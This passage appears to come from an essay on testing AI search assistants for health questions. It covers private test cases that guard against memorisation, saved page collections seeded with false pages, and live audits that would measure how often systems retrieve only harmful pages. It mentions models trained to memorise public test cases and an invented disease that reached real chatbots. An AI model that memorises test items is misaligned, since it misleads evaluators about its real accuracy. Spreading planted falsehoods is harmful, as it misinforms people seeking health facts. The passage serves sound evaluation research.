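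Publishing a whole test would let later models learn or look up the answers, so Wu and colleagues kept some of their cases private. Scores on the public and private cases correlated closely (0.95), which suggests that the public cases had not given any model an unfair advantage. When the researchers made two models memorise the public cases, those models scored almost perfectly on them but not on the private ones. A contamination test could use the same check.

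Using saved pages also prevents anyone outside the test from coming across the false ones, whereas the invented disease bixonimania reached real chatbots and a medical journal. However, saved pages go out of date, so experts would have to review the answers as new trials appear.

The harder objection is that a saved collection, unlike Google, lacks the links, site reputations and spam removal that help determine which pages people and AI systems see. Companies may also refuse to let outsiders replace the web search in their products. Researchers would then have to test the underlying model with their own search tool, which might choose worse pages than the real product does.

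Live audits could fill part of this gap if researchers saved the pages that each system retrieved and had experts check them. Researchers could then calculate a realistic value for h, the share of questions for which a system retrieves only harmful pages, and use the saved pages to measure how much accuracy falls as h rises. Nobody appears to have measured h for health searches. The audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos counted AI-generated sources without checking whether they were wrong, so it cannot be used to calculate h.
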